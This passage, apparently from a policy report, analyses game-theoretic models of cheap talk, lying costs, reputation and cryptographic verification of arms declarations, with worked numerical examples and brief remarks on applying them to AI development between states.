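The same illustrative numbers show how much the talk achieves. Let *L* be the cost that separates very tough states from fairly tough ones, and *H* the cost that separates fairly tough states from normal ones. Let *K* be the cost at which a state that has said Dove and heard Dove is indifferent between arming and holding back. When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, three equations in Baliga and Sjöström's article reduce to these:

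(*H* − *L*)*L* = (1 − *H*)*µ*

(1 − 2(*H* − *L*))*H* = *Ld*

(1 − *H*)(*µ* − *K*) − *LK* = −*Ld*

The first describes a state undecided between saying Hawk and falsely saying Dove. Saying Hawk avoids the cost of arming whenever it meets another fairly tough state, while saying Dove and arming gains it *µ* whenever it meets a normal one. The second describes a state undecided between saying Hawk and sincerely saying Dove. A sincere Dove saves on weapons but sometimes loses *d* to a very tough rival. The third defines *K*.

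With *d* at 1.2 and *µ* at 0.001, *L* is about 0.0625, *H* about 0.0772 and *K* about 0.0770. So roughly 6.2 percent of states are very tough, 1.5 percent are fairly tough and 92.3 percent are normal. Both states hold back in about 85 percent of pairings. Without talk, this never happens. In about 11.5 percent of pairings, a very tough state arms against a normal one that trusted it. Both arm in the remaining 3 percent, roughly.

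The table gives the average payoff of each option for three states, one from each group. The best option in each row is in bold.

| Cost of arming | Says Hawk | Says Dove, then arms | Says Dove, holds back if it hears Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (very tough) | −0.0296 | **−0.0291** | −0.0754 |
| 0.07 (fairly tough) | **−0.0690** | −0.0691 | −0.0760 |
| 0.50 (normal) | −0.4926 | −0.4991 | **−0.0823** |

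Without talk, each state would arm and lose the full cost of arming. Talk raises the normal state's payoff from −0.50 to about −0.08, even counting the times it loses 1.2 to a rival that lied.

Most of the liars in this example would prefer mutual restraint. Only states with costs below 0.001 would arm against a rival they knew to be peaceful, and they make up less than 2 percent of the very tough group. The others arm because a rival that says Dove has about a 6.3 percent chance of being very tough, and weapons are cheap enough for them to be worth buying against that risk.

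That 6.3 percent is slightly higher than the 6.2 percent chance before anyone spoke, so hearing Dove doesn't make a rival look any less likely to arm by choice. It helps because it rules out the fairly tough states in the middle. Once all the states with costs below 0.0625 are arming, fear would push those with costs up to 0.0770 to arm as well. But the states between 0.0625 and 0.0772 have all said Hawk. After two Doves, no states remain in that range, so fear doesn't push any others to arm.

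The arrangement is delicate because peace among the 92 percent depends on the fairly tough 1.5 percent saying Hawk. If they also said Dove, every state would send the same message and the race would again be certain. The fairly tough state in the table gains only about 0.0001 by saying Hawk instead of lying, and it is hard to picture a real government working out its interests that finely.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate their three groups with historical cases. In 1912 Churchill proposed a "naval holiday," a pause in building battleships, and Germany responded hawkishly. They count Britain as a sincere dove, and the arms race that followed is what their model predicts for a Dove and a Hawk. They count Hitler as an insincere dove for agreeing in 1935 to keep the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's. British leaders found his real strength hard to assess but thought trusting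 him was worth the risk.

Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. This example fits the model less well, because a Hawk message leads to restraint only if the other side has sent one too, and Gorbachev's announcement at the United Nations was very conciliatory. The cases show that governments use all three approaches, but Baliga and Sjöström chose them as illustrations, and the cases don't show whether the messages worked for the reasons in the model.

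### Warnings that a bluffer would not want believed

A message can also be informative if being believed puts the sender at risk. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, applies this to private threats. In many earlier models, a state that received a threat could only give in or stand firm, so a bluffer risked nothing because it could always back down. Trager points out that a threatened state can also build weapons, find allies or strike first, and that these reactions hurt the threatening state even if it backs down.

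His main historical case is from the fall of 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as possible, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that "a lasting weakening of Austria" would be against its interests. The reply cost Germany no money and did not commit it publicly. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. One Russian diplomat wrote that his government gave up the idea of war with Austria because of Bismarck's warning.

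Trager's explanation is that both governments knew the warning might drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk. He thinks this explains the case better than concern for reputation does, because the reply was too noncommittal for anyone to have caught Germany bluffing. Russia's private warning to Germany in July 1914 was also cheap talk, but German leaders discounted it. Whether such a warning works depends heavily on what each side already believes about the other.

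In Trager's numerical example, a target initially sees a 14 percent chance that another state would fight over some issue. In equilibrium, the other state threatens only 46 percent of the time, because a less determined state fears provoking a target that would rather prepare and fight than give in. After a threat, the target raises its estimate of the chance of a fight to 31 percent and backs down 66 percent of the time. If no threat comes, it lowers its estimate to zero and never backs down.

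Silence is less reassuring when the target is more likely to resist, because the most determined states then prefer to say nothing and attack it while it is unprepared. With one such set of numbers, a threat raises the target's estimate from 14 to 49 percent, while silence lowers it only to 13 percent. Trager illustrates this reasoning with Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. If Israel had threatened the attack first, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defenses.

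Talk conveys no information in Trager's model if the target's preparations would make no difference to a war, because a bluffer then has nothing to fear. It also conveys none if the threatening state is nearly sure the target will give in, since then every type makes the threat.

Trager's model is about threats and doesn't include declarations of numbers, but it suggests that an alarming declared total can be more credible than a reassuring one. A state that announces a large arsenal risks provoking a buildup or an alliance against it, so it needs a reason to make the announcement. Announcing a small arsenal doesn't carry that risk, although it may invite demands from a rival that believes the figure.

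### Where these results stop

Baliga and Sjöström's result holds only when *µ* is small. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), a later restatement of the model, explains why. If the rival is likely to be a state that arms whatever happens, nothing it says can persuade anyone to trust it. The worked example shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as *µ* rises.

| *µ* | Both restrain | One arms against a trusting rival | Both arm |
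|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 85% | 11.5% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 24% | 12% |

Even in the last row, only one state in a hundred would arm against a rival it knew to be peaceful, and the gain from doing so is a fiftieth of the average cost of arming. Talk is still better than silence, which would make a race certain. But a normal state that trusted a rival who said Dove would now face about a 16 percent chance that the rival would arm against it. A race for a very large prize, which some expect powerful AI to be, would be far beyond the range of this table.

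No set of messages could remove the exploitation. If any peace is possible, the most aggressive states must sometimes arm while their rivals do not, because the rivals would be safe only if those states revealed how aggressive they are, and they have no reason to do so. Baliga and Sjöström's model can therefore justify trusting a rival's words on average, but a government can't use it to tell whether a particular rival is lying.

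Whether talk informs also depends on what the two states are unsure about. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state has its own cost of arming, which the other doesn't know. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, where talk often fails, the states are unsure about the balance between attack and defense, which they share. The two results are compatible, but a government would have to know which kind of uncertainty was driving its arms race before it could rely on either.

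In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström argue that a third party who wants a conflict can also use cheap talk to make each side more afraid of the other. One of their examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

The messages in the arms race model also have little in common with a declared total. Hawk and Dove are about how ready a state is to arm in the future, which a count of existing weapons doesn't show. A government could perhaps use a high figure as its Hawk and a low one as its Dove, but only if its rival read the figures that way. The model also requires both states to speak, so it doesn't cover a government that publishes its total while its rival stays silent.

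Finally, the states may never reach the helpful equilibrium. They can always ignore each other's messages, in which case the race goes ahead as before. They could also end up in a second informative equilibrium. In the worked example, about half of all states say Hawk in this second equilibrium and both sides hold back only about half the time, although very tough states almost never catch a trusting rival. Two governments cannot tell from the payoffs which equilibrium they are in.

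Some arguments support expecting the more informative outcome. Trager notes that for threats to be meaningless, the least determined states would sometimes have to make threats that they would regret if anyone believed them. Wolitzky describes a result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for a version of Crawford and Sobel's model in which lying itself makes the sender even slightly worse off. If higher types never send lower messages and higher messages never lead to lower responses, then with evenly spread totals only the equilibrium with the most ranges remains. In the launcher example, that would rule out babbling and leave the equilibrium with three ranges.

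## The case that reputation and exposure make lying expensive

The small cost of lying in Chen, Kartik and Sobel's result could come from any source, including a bad conscience. Governments have a more concrete reason to hesitate, because a rival may discover the lie. If exposure is likely and damaging enough, some states that are arming will not falsely deny it, though skeptics expect all of them to.

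### How likely exposure has to be

Suppose a state gains *g* from a false declaration that nobody exposes, and zero from telling the truth. Its rivals expose the lie with probability *p*, and the state then loses *L*. The loss might consist of sanctions, a rival's buildup or disbelief the next time the state says something.

Much depends on whether exposure would undo the gain. Say a state understates its missiles so that its rival will postpone a buildup. If the rival learns the truth in time, it builds anyway and the lie gains nothing. The state then gets *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, so it is honest if (1 − *p*)*g* is no more than *pL*. Rearranged, this is

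*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the state has already used the quiet years to finish its own buildup, exposure comes too late. It keeps *g* whatever happens afterwards, so it is honest only if

*pL* ≥ *g*.

The table gives the lowest probability of exposure that keeps a state honest when *L* is 4.

| Gain from the lie | Exposure cancels the gain | Exposure comes after the gain is banked |
|---|---|---|
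| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.83 | Impossible |

The timing of exposure hardly matters for a lie worth 1, but it matters more than anything else for a lie worth 20. Even if exposure is certain, a state will tell the lie worth 20 if it can keep more than a fifth of the gain, because that exceeds the penalty of 4.

Rivals also make mistakes, and an honest state may suffer from a false accusation. If this happens with probability 0.1, rivals have to be better at catching liars for honesty to remain the better choice. The detection thresholds for a lie worth 1 rise from 0.20 to 0.28 and from 0.25 to 0.35.

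States differ in how much they would gain by lying, so a penalty usually deters some of them and not others. In the earlier case, 30 percent of rivals are secretly arming. Suppose that their gains from a false denial are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that *L* is still 4. If lies are exposed 60 percent of the time and exposure cancels the gain, a state lies only if it would gain more than 6. Then 40 percent of the arming states issue a denial, and a government that hears one should lower its estimate of the chance that the rival is arming from 30 percent to about 15 percent.

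| Chance of exposure | Chance that a state is arming, given its denial (exposure cancels the gain) | The same, if the gain is already banked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 28% | 28% |
| 40% | 24% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% | 25% |
| 80% | 0% | 23% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |

A denial is therefore slightly informative when the risk of exposure is moderate, and convincing only when the risk is high. The table treats each state's gain as fixed, but in practice a state would gain less from a denial that few governments believe, so states would lie somewhat less often.

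### Why a false total is hard to expose

Declaring only a total gives a lying state a margin of safety, because a rival must find more weapons than the state declared to prove the lie. Suppose a state has 400 missile launchers and declares 300. If the rival has a 70 percent chance of finding each launcher, and the chances are independent, it will find about 280 on average and has only about a 1 percent chance of finding the 301 it needs. Its chance of exposing the lie rises to nearly half if it has a 75 percent chance of finding each launcher, and to almost 100 percent if it has an 80 percent chance.

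A state that declared 390 would be safe at all three levels. Small lies about totals are therefore much safer than large ones, and a liar needs a good idea of what its rival's satellites can see. Overstating is safer still, because a rival that finds only 200 of 300 declared launchers can't show that the other 100 don't exist.

### Exaggeration that the rival can correct

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model of partly shared interests. The cost rises at an increasing rate as the lie gets larger. It may come from the risk of a penalty or the work of falsifying evidence, which for an army might mean building dummy launchers and forging records.

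In the earlier launcher example, the largest plausible arsenal is 1,000 and the bias, *b*, is 0.05, or 50 launchers. The example can be extended so that a state with *t* launchers that declares *m* also loses *k*(*m* − *t*)², where *k* measures how heavily lying is penalized.

When *k* is 1, a state with 400 launchers declares about 450. Its rival knows that states exaggerate by 50, so it subtracts 50 and acts on the true figure. The state gains nothing by exaggerating, but it can't stop, because its rival would read an honest 400 as 350.

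A state exaggerates up to the point where the gain from claiming slightly more equals the loss from telling a larger lie. Claiming slightly more raises the rival's estimate by about the same amount, which increases the state's payoff by 2*b* per unit. The larger lie reduces the payoff by 2*k*(*m* − *t*) per unit. These are equal when the exaggeration, *m* − *t*, is *b*/*k*. States with very few launchers exaggerate less, and a state with none admits it.

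States with close to 1,000 launchers have little room to exaggerate, because nobody would believe a claim above 1,000. With *k* at 1, every state with more than about 931 launchers declares 1,000, and the rival treats them all as having about 966.

| Cost of lying, *k* | Typical exaggeration | States that all declare 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 launchers | Those with more than about 880 |
| 1 | 50 launchers | Those with more than about 931 |
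| 5 | 10 launchers | Those with more than about 984 |

With *k* at 1, the rival can work out the exact total for more than nine states in ten, whereas cheap talk in the same example conveyed only three broad ranges. Kartik proves that some pooling at the top remains however heavy the penalty for lying, at least when states with larger arsenals never make smaller claims. Pooling remains because claims have a ceiling. Without one, states could always exaggerate a little more to set themselves apart from those with smaller arsenals.

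The result reverses for a state that wants to look weak. It understates its arsenal, and the states with the fewest launchers all declare zero because they can't go lower. When *k* is 1, a declaration of zero could come from any state with up to about 69 launchers. Zero is the least precise declaration in this model, although it is the one a government trying to reassure a rival would most like to make.

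De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran a laboratory study in which people could send free messages, spend money as a signal, or do both, and found that Kartik's model fit the results best. But in that model, the total is the only thing the receiver doesn't know. It knows which way the sender wants to mislead it and how much lying would hurt the sender. A rival that guessed the direction wrong would add 50 launchers when it should have subtracted them.

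### A name for honesty

No court fines governments for false declarations, but the political scientist Anne Sartori argued in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) that they face a penalty in later diplomacy. In her model, messages carry no direct penalty, but states deal with each other repeatedly and care much more about some disputes than others. A state caught bluffing by its rivals finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future.

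A state with a reputation for honesty can admit that a minor issue matters little to it, concede, and still expect to be believed when it says another issue is worth a war. If it bluffs over the minor issue, it risks not being believed about the major one.

Suppose credibility is worth 1 in each future dispute and a government values each dispute at 80 percent of the one before. If a lie destroys its credibility for good, it loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, for a total of 4, the value of *L* used above. If its rivals forgive it after three disputes, it loses only about 1.95. The chance of exposure needed to deter a lie worth 1 then rises from 20 to 34 percent, or from 25 to 51 percent if the government keeps the gain even when the lie is exposed. A government that expects to fall from power soon, or to be at war within the year, has even less to lose.

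This kind of penalty works only on states that others already believe to some extent. If two enemies have ignored each other's statements for decades, neither loses anything when the other exposes its lie. Babbling therefore remains an equilibrium even if the same states interact forever. Reputation can sustain honest diplomacy, but it is much less clear how it would lead two such enemies to begin it.

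A reputation for honesty is also different from a reputation for peacefulness. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) model a player that announces what it will do before doing it. The honest type keeps its word whenever it can. The players it deals with see only its current announcement and whether it has kept its word before. An aggressive state that announced 500 new missiles every year and built them would have a perfect record by this standard. Its rivals would have good reason to believe next year's figure, but the record wouldn't make them any safer.

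### Leaders who can lose their jobs

A lie might damage the reputation of the country or only that of the leader who told it, and *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith 2002) compares the two cases. If foreign governments blame the country, its citizens can't repair the damage by changing leaders. But if foreign governments blame the leader, a successor starts with a clean record, so citizens have an incentive to remove a leader whose bluff has failed. The leader may care more about the risk of losing office than about the country's credibility ten years later. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy should be more effective when leaders are accountable at home.

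This means that foreign governments may get more honesty if they trust a country again as soon as it replaces a dishonest leader. Its citizens then have a reason to remove such a leader, which they would not have if the distrust were permanent.

The argument depends on citizens objecting to the lie. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. A false missile count that fooled an enemy might even be popular. The threat of removal also means little to a dictator or to a president in the last months of a final term.

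### Whether states have reputations at all

Some scholars doubt that governments judge one another by their records. In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Mercer argues that leaders explain an adversary's decision to back down by its circumstances rather than by a weak nature, so they don't expect it to back down again.

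Daryl Press later studied the European crises of the 1930s and US-Soviet relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American officials predicted an opponent's behavior based on whether it had backed down before. He thought the opponent's current power and interests explained their expectations much better.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 that the critics should have looked for the effect of past behavior before crises, in leaders' decisions about whom to challenge. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already factored an opponent's past behavior into their view of its interests, so they have little reason to mention that behavior.

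In records of military disputes from 1816 to 2001, a country that had yielded without using force the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. This comparison accounts for how often each country got into disputes. Countries that had no part in the original dispute also became more likely to issue a challenge, though the effect was smaller. When a country had yielded over territory, the chance of a new territorial challenge was more than fifteen times as high.

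One of their examples, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, shows that a reputation can influence a decision without reliably predicting what will happen. Argentina's foreign minister reasoned that Britain had been making deals instead of fighting since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia, and would do so again, but Britain sent a fleet.

According to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, scholars increasingly agree that international reputations exist and that both states and leaders have them. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) ran two survey experiments, one about a conflict between the United States and Iran, and found large reputation effects for countries and moderate ones for leaders. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, a country that changed its leader after backing down was no less likely to be challenged than one that kept its leader. This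 complicates Guisinger and Smith's argument, because citizens who remove a dishonest leader may recover only part of what they lost through the lie.

But most of this evidence is about resolve, a state's willingness to risk war. Accuracy about arsenals is a different trait, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave open how widely a reputation for honesty carries over from one setting to another.

According to Mercer, leaders blame an adversary's character for behavior they dislike and attribute welcome behavior to circumstances. If so, they would take one false declaration as confirmation that a rival is a liar, but would conclude from ten accurate ones only that it had had nothing to hide. The rival would earn little trust by being honest, and so would have little trust to lose by lying.

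### Saving up credit for one large lie

If honesty earns trust, a hostile state can earn it too. This is the main objection to relying on a state's record, and it comes from the economics of reputation. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person with unknown motives. That person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. The paper explains why such a reputation is worth building and when it is worth using to deceive.

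Suppose a hostile state would lose 4 if its lie were exposed, and exposure is fairly likely. Under the honesty condition, it will tell the truth when a lie would gain it only 1, but it will lie when it could gain 20. Until it gets such a chance, it behaves exactly as an honest state would.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is hostile, and the rival then makes ten accurate declarations about minor matters. If hostile states never lie about such things, the government's estimate should stay at 50 percent. If a hostile state would have a 10 percent chance of lying and giving itself away in each declaration, the estimate should fall to about 26 percent. The rival's good record gives it more to lose by lying, but the government may now feel safe enough to spend less on watching it, which makes a large lie more rewarding and harder to detect.

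A long series of accurate figures is therefore less reassuring than it looks. A state may have reported one kind of weapon correctly for decades because its rivals could estimate the number anyway. That record would be little evidence of how it would report a weapon its rivals could not see. Patell and Guest see a similar danger in promises about powerful AI, since an aggressive state could feign restraint until it was strong enough to break its word.

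One defense is to raise the stakes gradually, so that a party with bad intentions always has more to lose later than it could gain now. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds that this arrangement is best for both sides when their interests may conflict sharply. The sharper the possible conflict, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow. The hidden motives in the model are the receiver's, so it fits a government deciding how much to tell a rival that might misuse the information.

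Starting small mostly postpones the problem. The last round has the highest stakes, and by then a hostile party no longer needs a reputation for honesty. Governments also rarely get to choose the order, since a crisis can force them to deal with the largest question first.

### Public and private reassurance

Making every reassurance public, so that everyone will know if it proves false, is one way to use the threat of a damaged reputation to deter lying. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) show in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* that this can backfire.

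In each period of the model, an old member of one group and a young member of another play a stag hunt. Some groups are bad and always choose conflict. Each person remembers only whether the opponent they met when young seemed peaceful, and this impression is sometimes wrong. Before the two players act, the older one can send a costly private reassurance. Free messages carry no information in the basic model, so the results are about costly signals rather than cheap talk.

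When the message is moderately costly to send, peaceful people sometimes send it after an alarming experience and never after a good one. Members of bad groups copy them just often enough to leave the receiver undecided. These private messages prevent some conflicts from starting, but they don't shorten the others, because a conflict ends only when somebody mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens 10 percent of the time, conflicts last ten periods on average.

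The outcome can be very different if messages sometimes leak. When a leaked reassurance leads to peace, later generations may trust each other permanently. When it leads to conflict, they may distrust each other permanently, even if both groups are peaceful. Both outcomes can occur under the same conditions, however small the chance of a leak. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call them the peace trap and the conflict trap. They favor public pledges where people reliably forgive after one visible success, and private channels everywhere else.

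Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also argue that leaks make conflicts last longer, but this result looks doubtful. Their proof covers messages so cheap that even peaceful senders choose conflict after sending one. A receiver that expected this would have no reason to hold back.

If a published total turns out to be false, or a rival wrongly concludes that it is, every other government learns of it at the same time. A state that gave its rival the same figure in private would have less to lose by lying, but a mistaken accusation would also do less lasting damage.

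### Sealed declarations

A government can make its own lies easier to expose, even if it can't do much about how tempting they are. It could publish the location of every launcher, but Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, note that states are reluctant to hand over militarily significant data too early, which can hold up negotiations. They propose that a state declare everything at the outset in sealed form and reveal it later, piece by piece.

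A simple version for a state that declares 300 launchers would work like this:

1. The state writes a full inventory, giving the serial number and location of each launcher on a certain date.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry. Without this, a rival could test its guesses about where the launchers are.
3. It puts each entry through a cryptographic hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. With a good hash function, it is not practical to work back from the string to the text, or to find a second text that gives the same string.
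4. It puts the 300 strings together, hashes them again, and publishes the resulting string beside the total.
5. Later, it releases the 300 strings and opens as many entries as it chooses by giving their text and random numbers. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that these entries were in the inventory from the beginning.

Suppose the state has 400 launchers but leaves 100 off its itemized list. If it had published only a total of 300, its rival would have to find 301 launchers to prove the lie. With the list, the rival needs to find only one launcher that isn't on it.

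If the rival has evidence of one launcher picked at random from the 400, that evidence has a 25 percent chance of exposing the lie. With five launchers the chance is about 76 percent, and with ten it is about 95 percent. When *L* is 4 and exposure cancels the gain, seven launchers are enough to deter even the lie worth 20.

The real chances of detection would be lower, because a state would take most care to hide the launchers it had left off the list. But it has to write the list without knowing what its rival has already photographed. Old satellite images that couldn't disprove a total could show a launcher missing from the list, and it is too late for the state to hide anything from them.

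The seal commits the state to what it wrote, even if that is false. If the inventory leaves out 100 launchers, the strings will still match. Philippe and colleagues therefore combine their escrow with inspections that check step by step whether the declaration is correct and complete. The inspections can proceed as diplomacy progresses, and they apply the idea to a possible denuclearization of North Korea. Without inspections, a rival can check a sealed declaration only against its own intelligence.

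Delay also weakens the deterrent. A lying state that opens its inventory after ten years has had ten years to benefit from the lie, so the harder condition, *pL* ≥ *g*, is more likely to apply. It might also refuse to open the inventory and blame worsening relations. An honest state might do the same, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a lie. If a liar has an even chance of refusing, ten random finds expose it only about 47 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

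Related proposals also have states commit now and be checked later. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, suggested this for warheads, observing that most states were still reluctant to declare how many they had. Podvig and Rodgers (2017), in *Deferred Verification*, applied it to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that make nuclear weapons possible. Under a treaty ending production of these materials for weapons, states would declare their complete stocks, which would be verified later.

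Other cryptographic tools, called zero-knowledge proofs, let a state prove a claim about a sealed list without revealing the list's contents. A state could use the proofs in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) to show that its recorded warheads stayed within a treaty limit. Other states would not need to trust its arithmetic, but the proof would not reveal a warhead that the state never recorded.

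A state can go further by letting others look at some of what it has declared. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could do this on its own initiative. In the report's example, a state promises to limit its silo-based missiles and seals a declaration of which silos are empty. A public random number generator then picks some of these silos, so the state can't choose which ones to show, and satellites photograph them.

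Suppose a state declares 100 silos empty but has hidden missiles in 20 of them. If it has to show ten silos picked at random, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one will contain a missile. The declaration is then no longer really unverified, even though no treaty requires the state to open anything. However, the check covers only the silos on the list, so it would miss a missile on a truck in the forest.

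## The case that disclosure can make a rivalry more dangerous

Sealed inventories and random checks make an honest declaration easier to believe, but a government that has broken no promise may still not want its rivals to know the truth. In 1932, during talks on general disarmament, Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections because they might show how far the country's stocks of war material had fallen. Some were at "a dangerously low level," which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. An honest and believable declaration of those stocks would have revealed the same weakness, even without inspectors.

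British leaders also worried about how disclosure would look to France, which Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to protect against a German attack. France would have had reason to doubt that promise if it had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard."

### Catching cheats without helping an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use the British case to help explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though states spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman show that if giving a rival access carried no military risk, two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because each could give the other enough access to remove any fear of cheating. That fear, the usual explanation, is therefore not enough to explain why deals are rare.

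Access is risky because a rival that can see whether a state is arming may also see how to defeat it. For a deal to work, the rival's chance of detecting secret arming must be high enough to make cheating unattractive (the transparency requirement), but the access must not improve the rival's prospects in a war so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal (the security requirement). These requirements set a minimum and a maximum chance of detection. If the rival's own intelligence doesn't provide the minimum, a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

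Suppose two states split a territory worth 100 evenly, and the split is fixed. The rival has an even chance of winning the whole territory in a war, but would suffer losses worth 10 either way. War is therefore worth 40 to it, so it keeps its 50. It would attack if access to the other state's forces raised its chance of winning above 60 percent. Without access, its own intelligence would catch cheating 40 percent of the time, and access could raise that figure. If every 10 points of extra detection also add 2 points to the rival's chance of winning, detection can rise to 90 percent before the rival would gain by attacking. If they add 4 points, the limit is 65 percent.

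For the floor, suppose a state caught cheating loses its gain and incurs a penalty of 4, as in the earlier examples of lying.

| Gain from cheating | Detection needed | Access reveals few other secrets (ceiling 90%) | Access reveals many (ceiling 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Deal without access | Deal without access |
| 4 | 50% | Deal with access | Deal with access |
| 20 | 83% | Deal with access | No deal |

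Between the world wars, battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily count them, so the great powers were able to limit them by treaty without inspections. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, partly because a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers.

The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1987 shows how negotiators can make more verification acceptable by limiting what it reveals. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

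Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they examine account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, but those races involved only a handful of negotiations.

### Why an unchecked total looks like a compromise

A published total doesn't show a rival where the weapons are or how to destroy them, but it also does little to help the rival catch cheating. A state that cheats can avoid detection as long as the rival finds no more weapons than the total allows. In the example, the chance of detection would stay close to 40 percent, which is enough in the top row, where the rival didn't need the total anyway, but far too little in the bottom row.

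Even a total can be harmful to disclose. In Britain's case, the size of the stocks was itself the secret. A series of totals can also reveal more than a single total. The American warhead figures, for example, show how much the stockpile grew or shrank in each year since 1962.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sees the same danger in reports on the computing power that countries use to train AI. Even aggregate figures, if released regularly, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the figures with satellite images, electricity use and hiring records to estimate how fast a country could expand its AI program. Better systems could also analyze the figures later, so a country can't know how much it is revealing when it publishes them.

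These risks are another reason a refusal to disclose is hard to interpret. Coe and Vaynman prove in an appendix that, without a deal, a state in their model refuses monitoring even when everybody already knows it is arming. Its aim is to protect its position in case of a war, not to hide its decision to arm.

### Deterrence by doubt

Disclosure may also affect what a weak state builds next. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that has advanced weapons and a small power that doesn't. The small power can pay to try to acquire some, but the attempt may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost almost nothing and never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

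The big power's leader may be a dove, an opportunist or a hawk. Doves won't attack, opportunists will attack only if they think the small power is probably unarmed, and hawks will attack whether or not it is armed.

If the small power's arsenal is always known, being unarmed invites an attack from every opportunist, so it tries to arm unless weapons are very expensive. If its arsenal is unknown, some opportunists hold back in case it is armed. This "deterrence by doubt" gives the small power some of the protection of weapons without the cost, so it has less reason to build them.

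The doubt can last only if small powers that do have weapons also keep quiet. They have a reason to, because the big power can't tell an ordinary small power from a "crazy" one that might share its weapons with terrorists. Showing off an arsenal could make an ordinary state look "crazy" and provoke an attack. A North Korean vice foreign minister reportedly warned visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if they went home and said it had nuclear weapons. Baliga and Sjöström also mention Israel's nuclear policy and Iraq under Saddam Hussein, though Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation of Iraq's behavior.

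Suppose half of the big power's possible leaders are doves, 30 percent are opportunists and 20 percent are hawks. Half of all attempts to acquire weapons succeed, and an attempt costs 44 percent of the value it would be expected to add to the small power's defense in a war. An ordinary small power is therefore indifferent between arming and not arming when it sees a 44 percent chance of attack. The model gives the following results, using illustrative values for the harm the small power's weapons could do to the big power.

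| | Arsenal always disclosed | Arsenal never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Small power tries to arm | 100% | 46% |
| Small power ends up armed | 50% | 23% |
| Big power attacks | 35% | 44% |

Ambiguity cuts the spread of weapons by more than half but makes an attack more likely, since some opportunists now attack without knowing whether their opponent is armed. With these numbers, both sides still prefer ambiguity, because the big power faces fewer weapons and an ordinary small power avoids the cost of building them. But when leaders' eagerness to attack is spread evenly, as it is here, any ambiguity that reduces arming also makes attacks more frequent. Someone who cares mainly about preventing war could reasonably choose disclosure.

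The argument also depends on what weapons cost. If they are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them even with its weakness exposed, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether it succeeded.

### When cheap talk triggers inspections

The big power can also send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström find that only two messages matter: a tough one that amounts to demanding inspections, and a conciliatory one that leaves the ambiguity in place.

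Opportunists, who fall between doves and hawks, send the tough message because they most want to know whether the small power is armed before deciding whether to attack. The small power responds by trying to arm, and it lets inspectors in if it succeeds. Doves and hawks both send the conciliatory message. The inspectors' findings would not change what either does, so they care only about keeping the small power unarmed.

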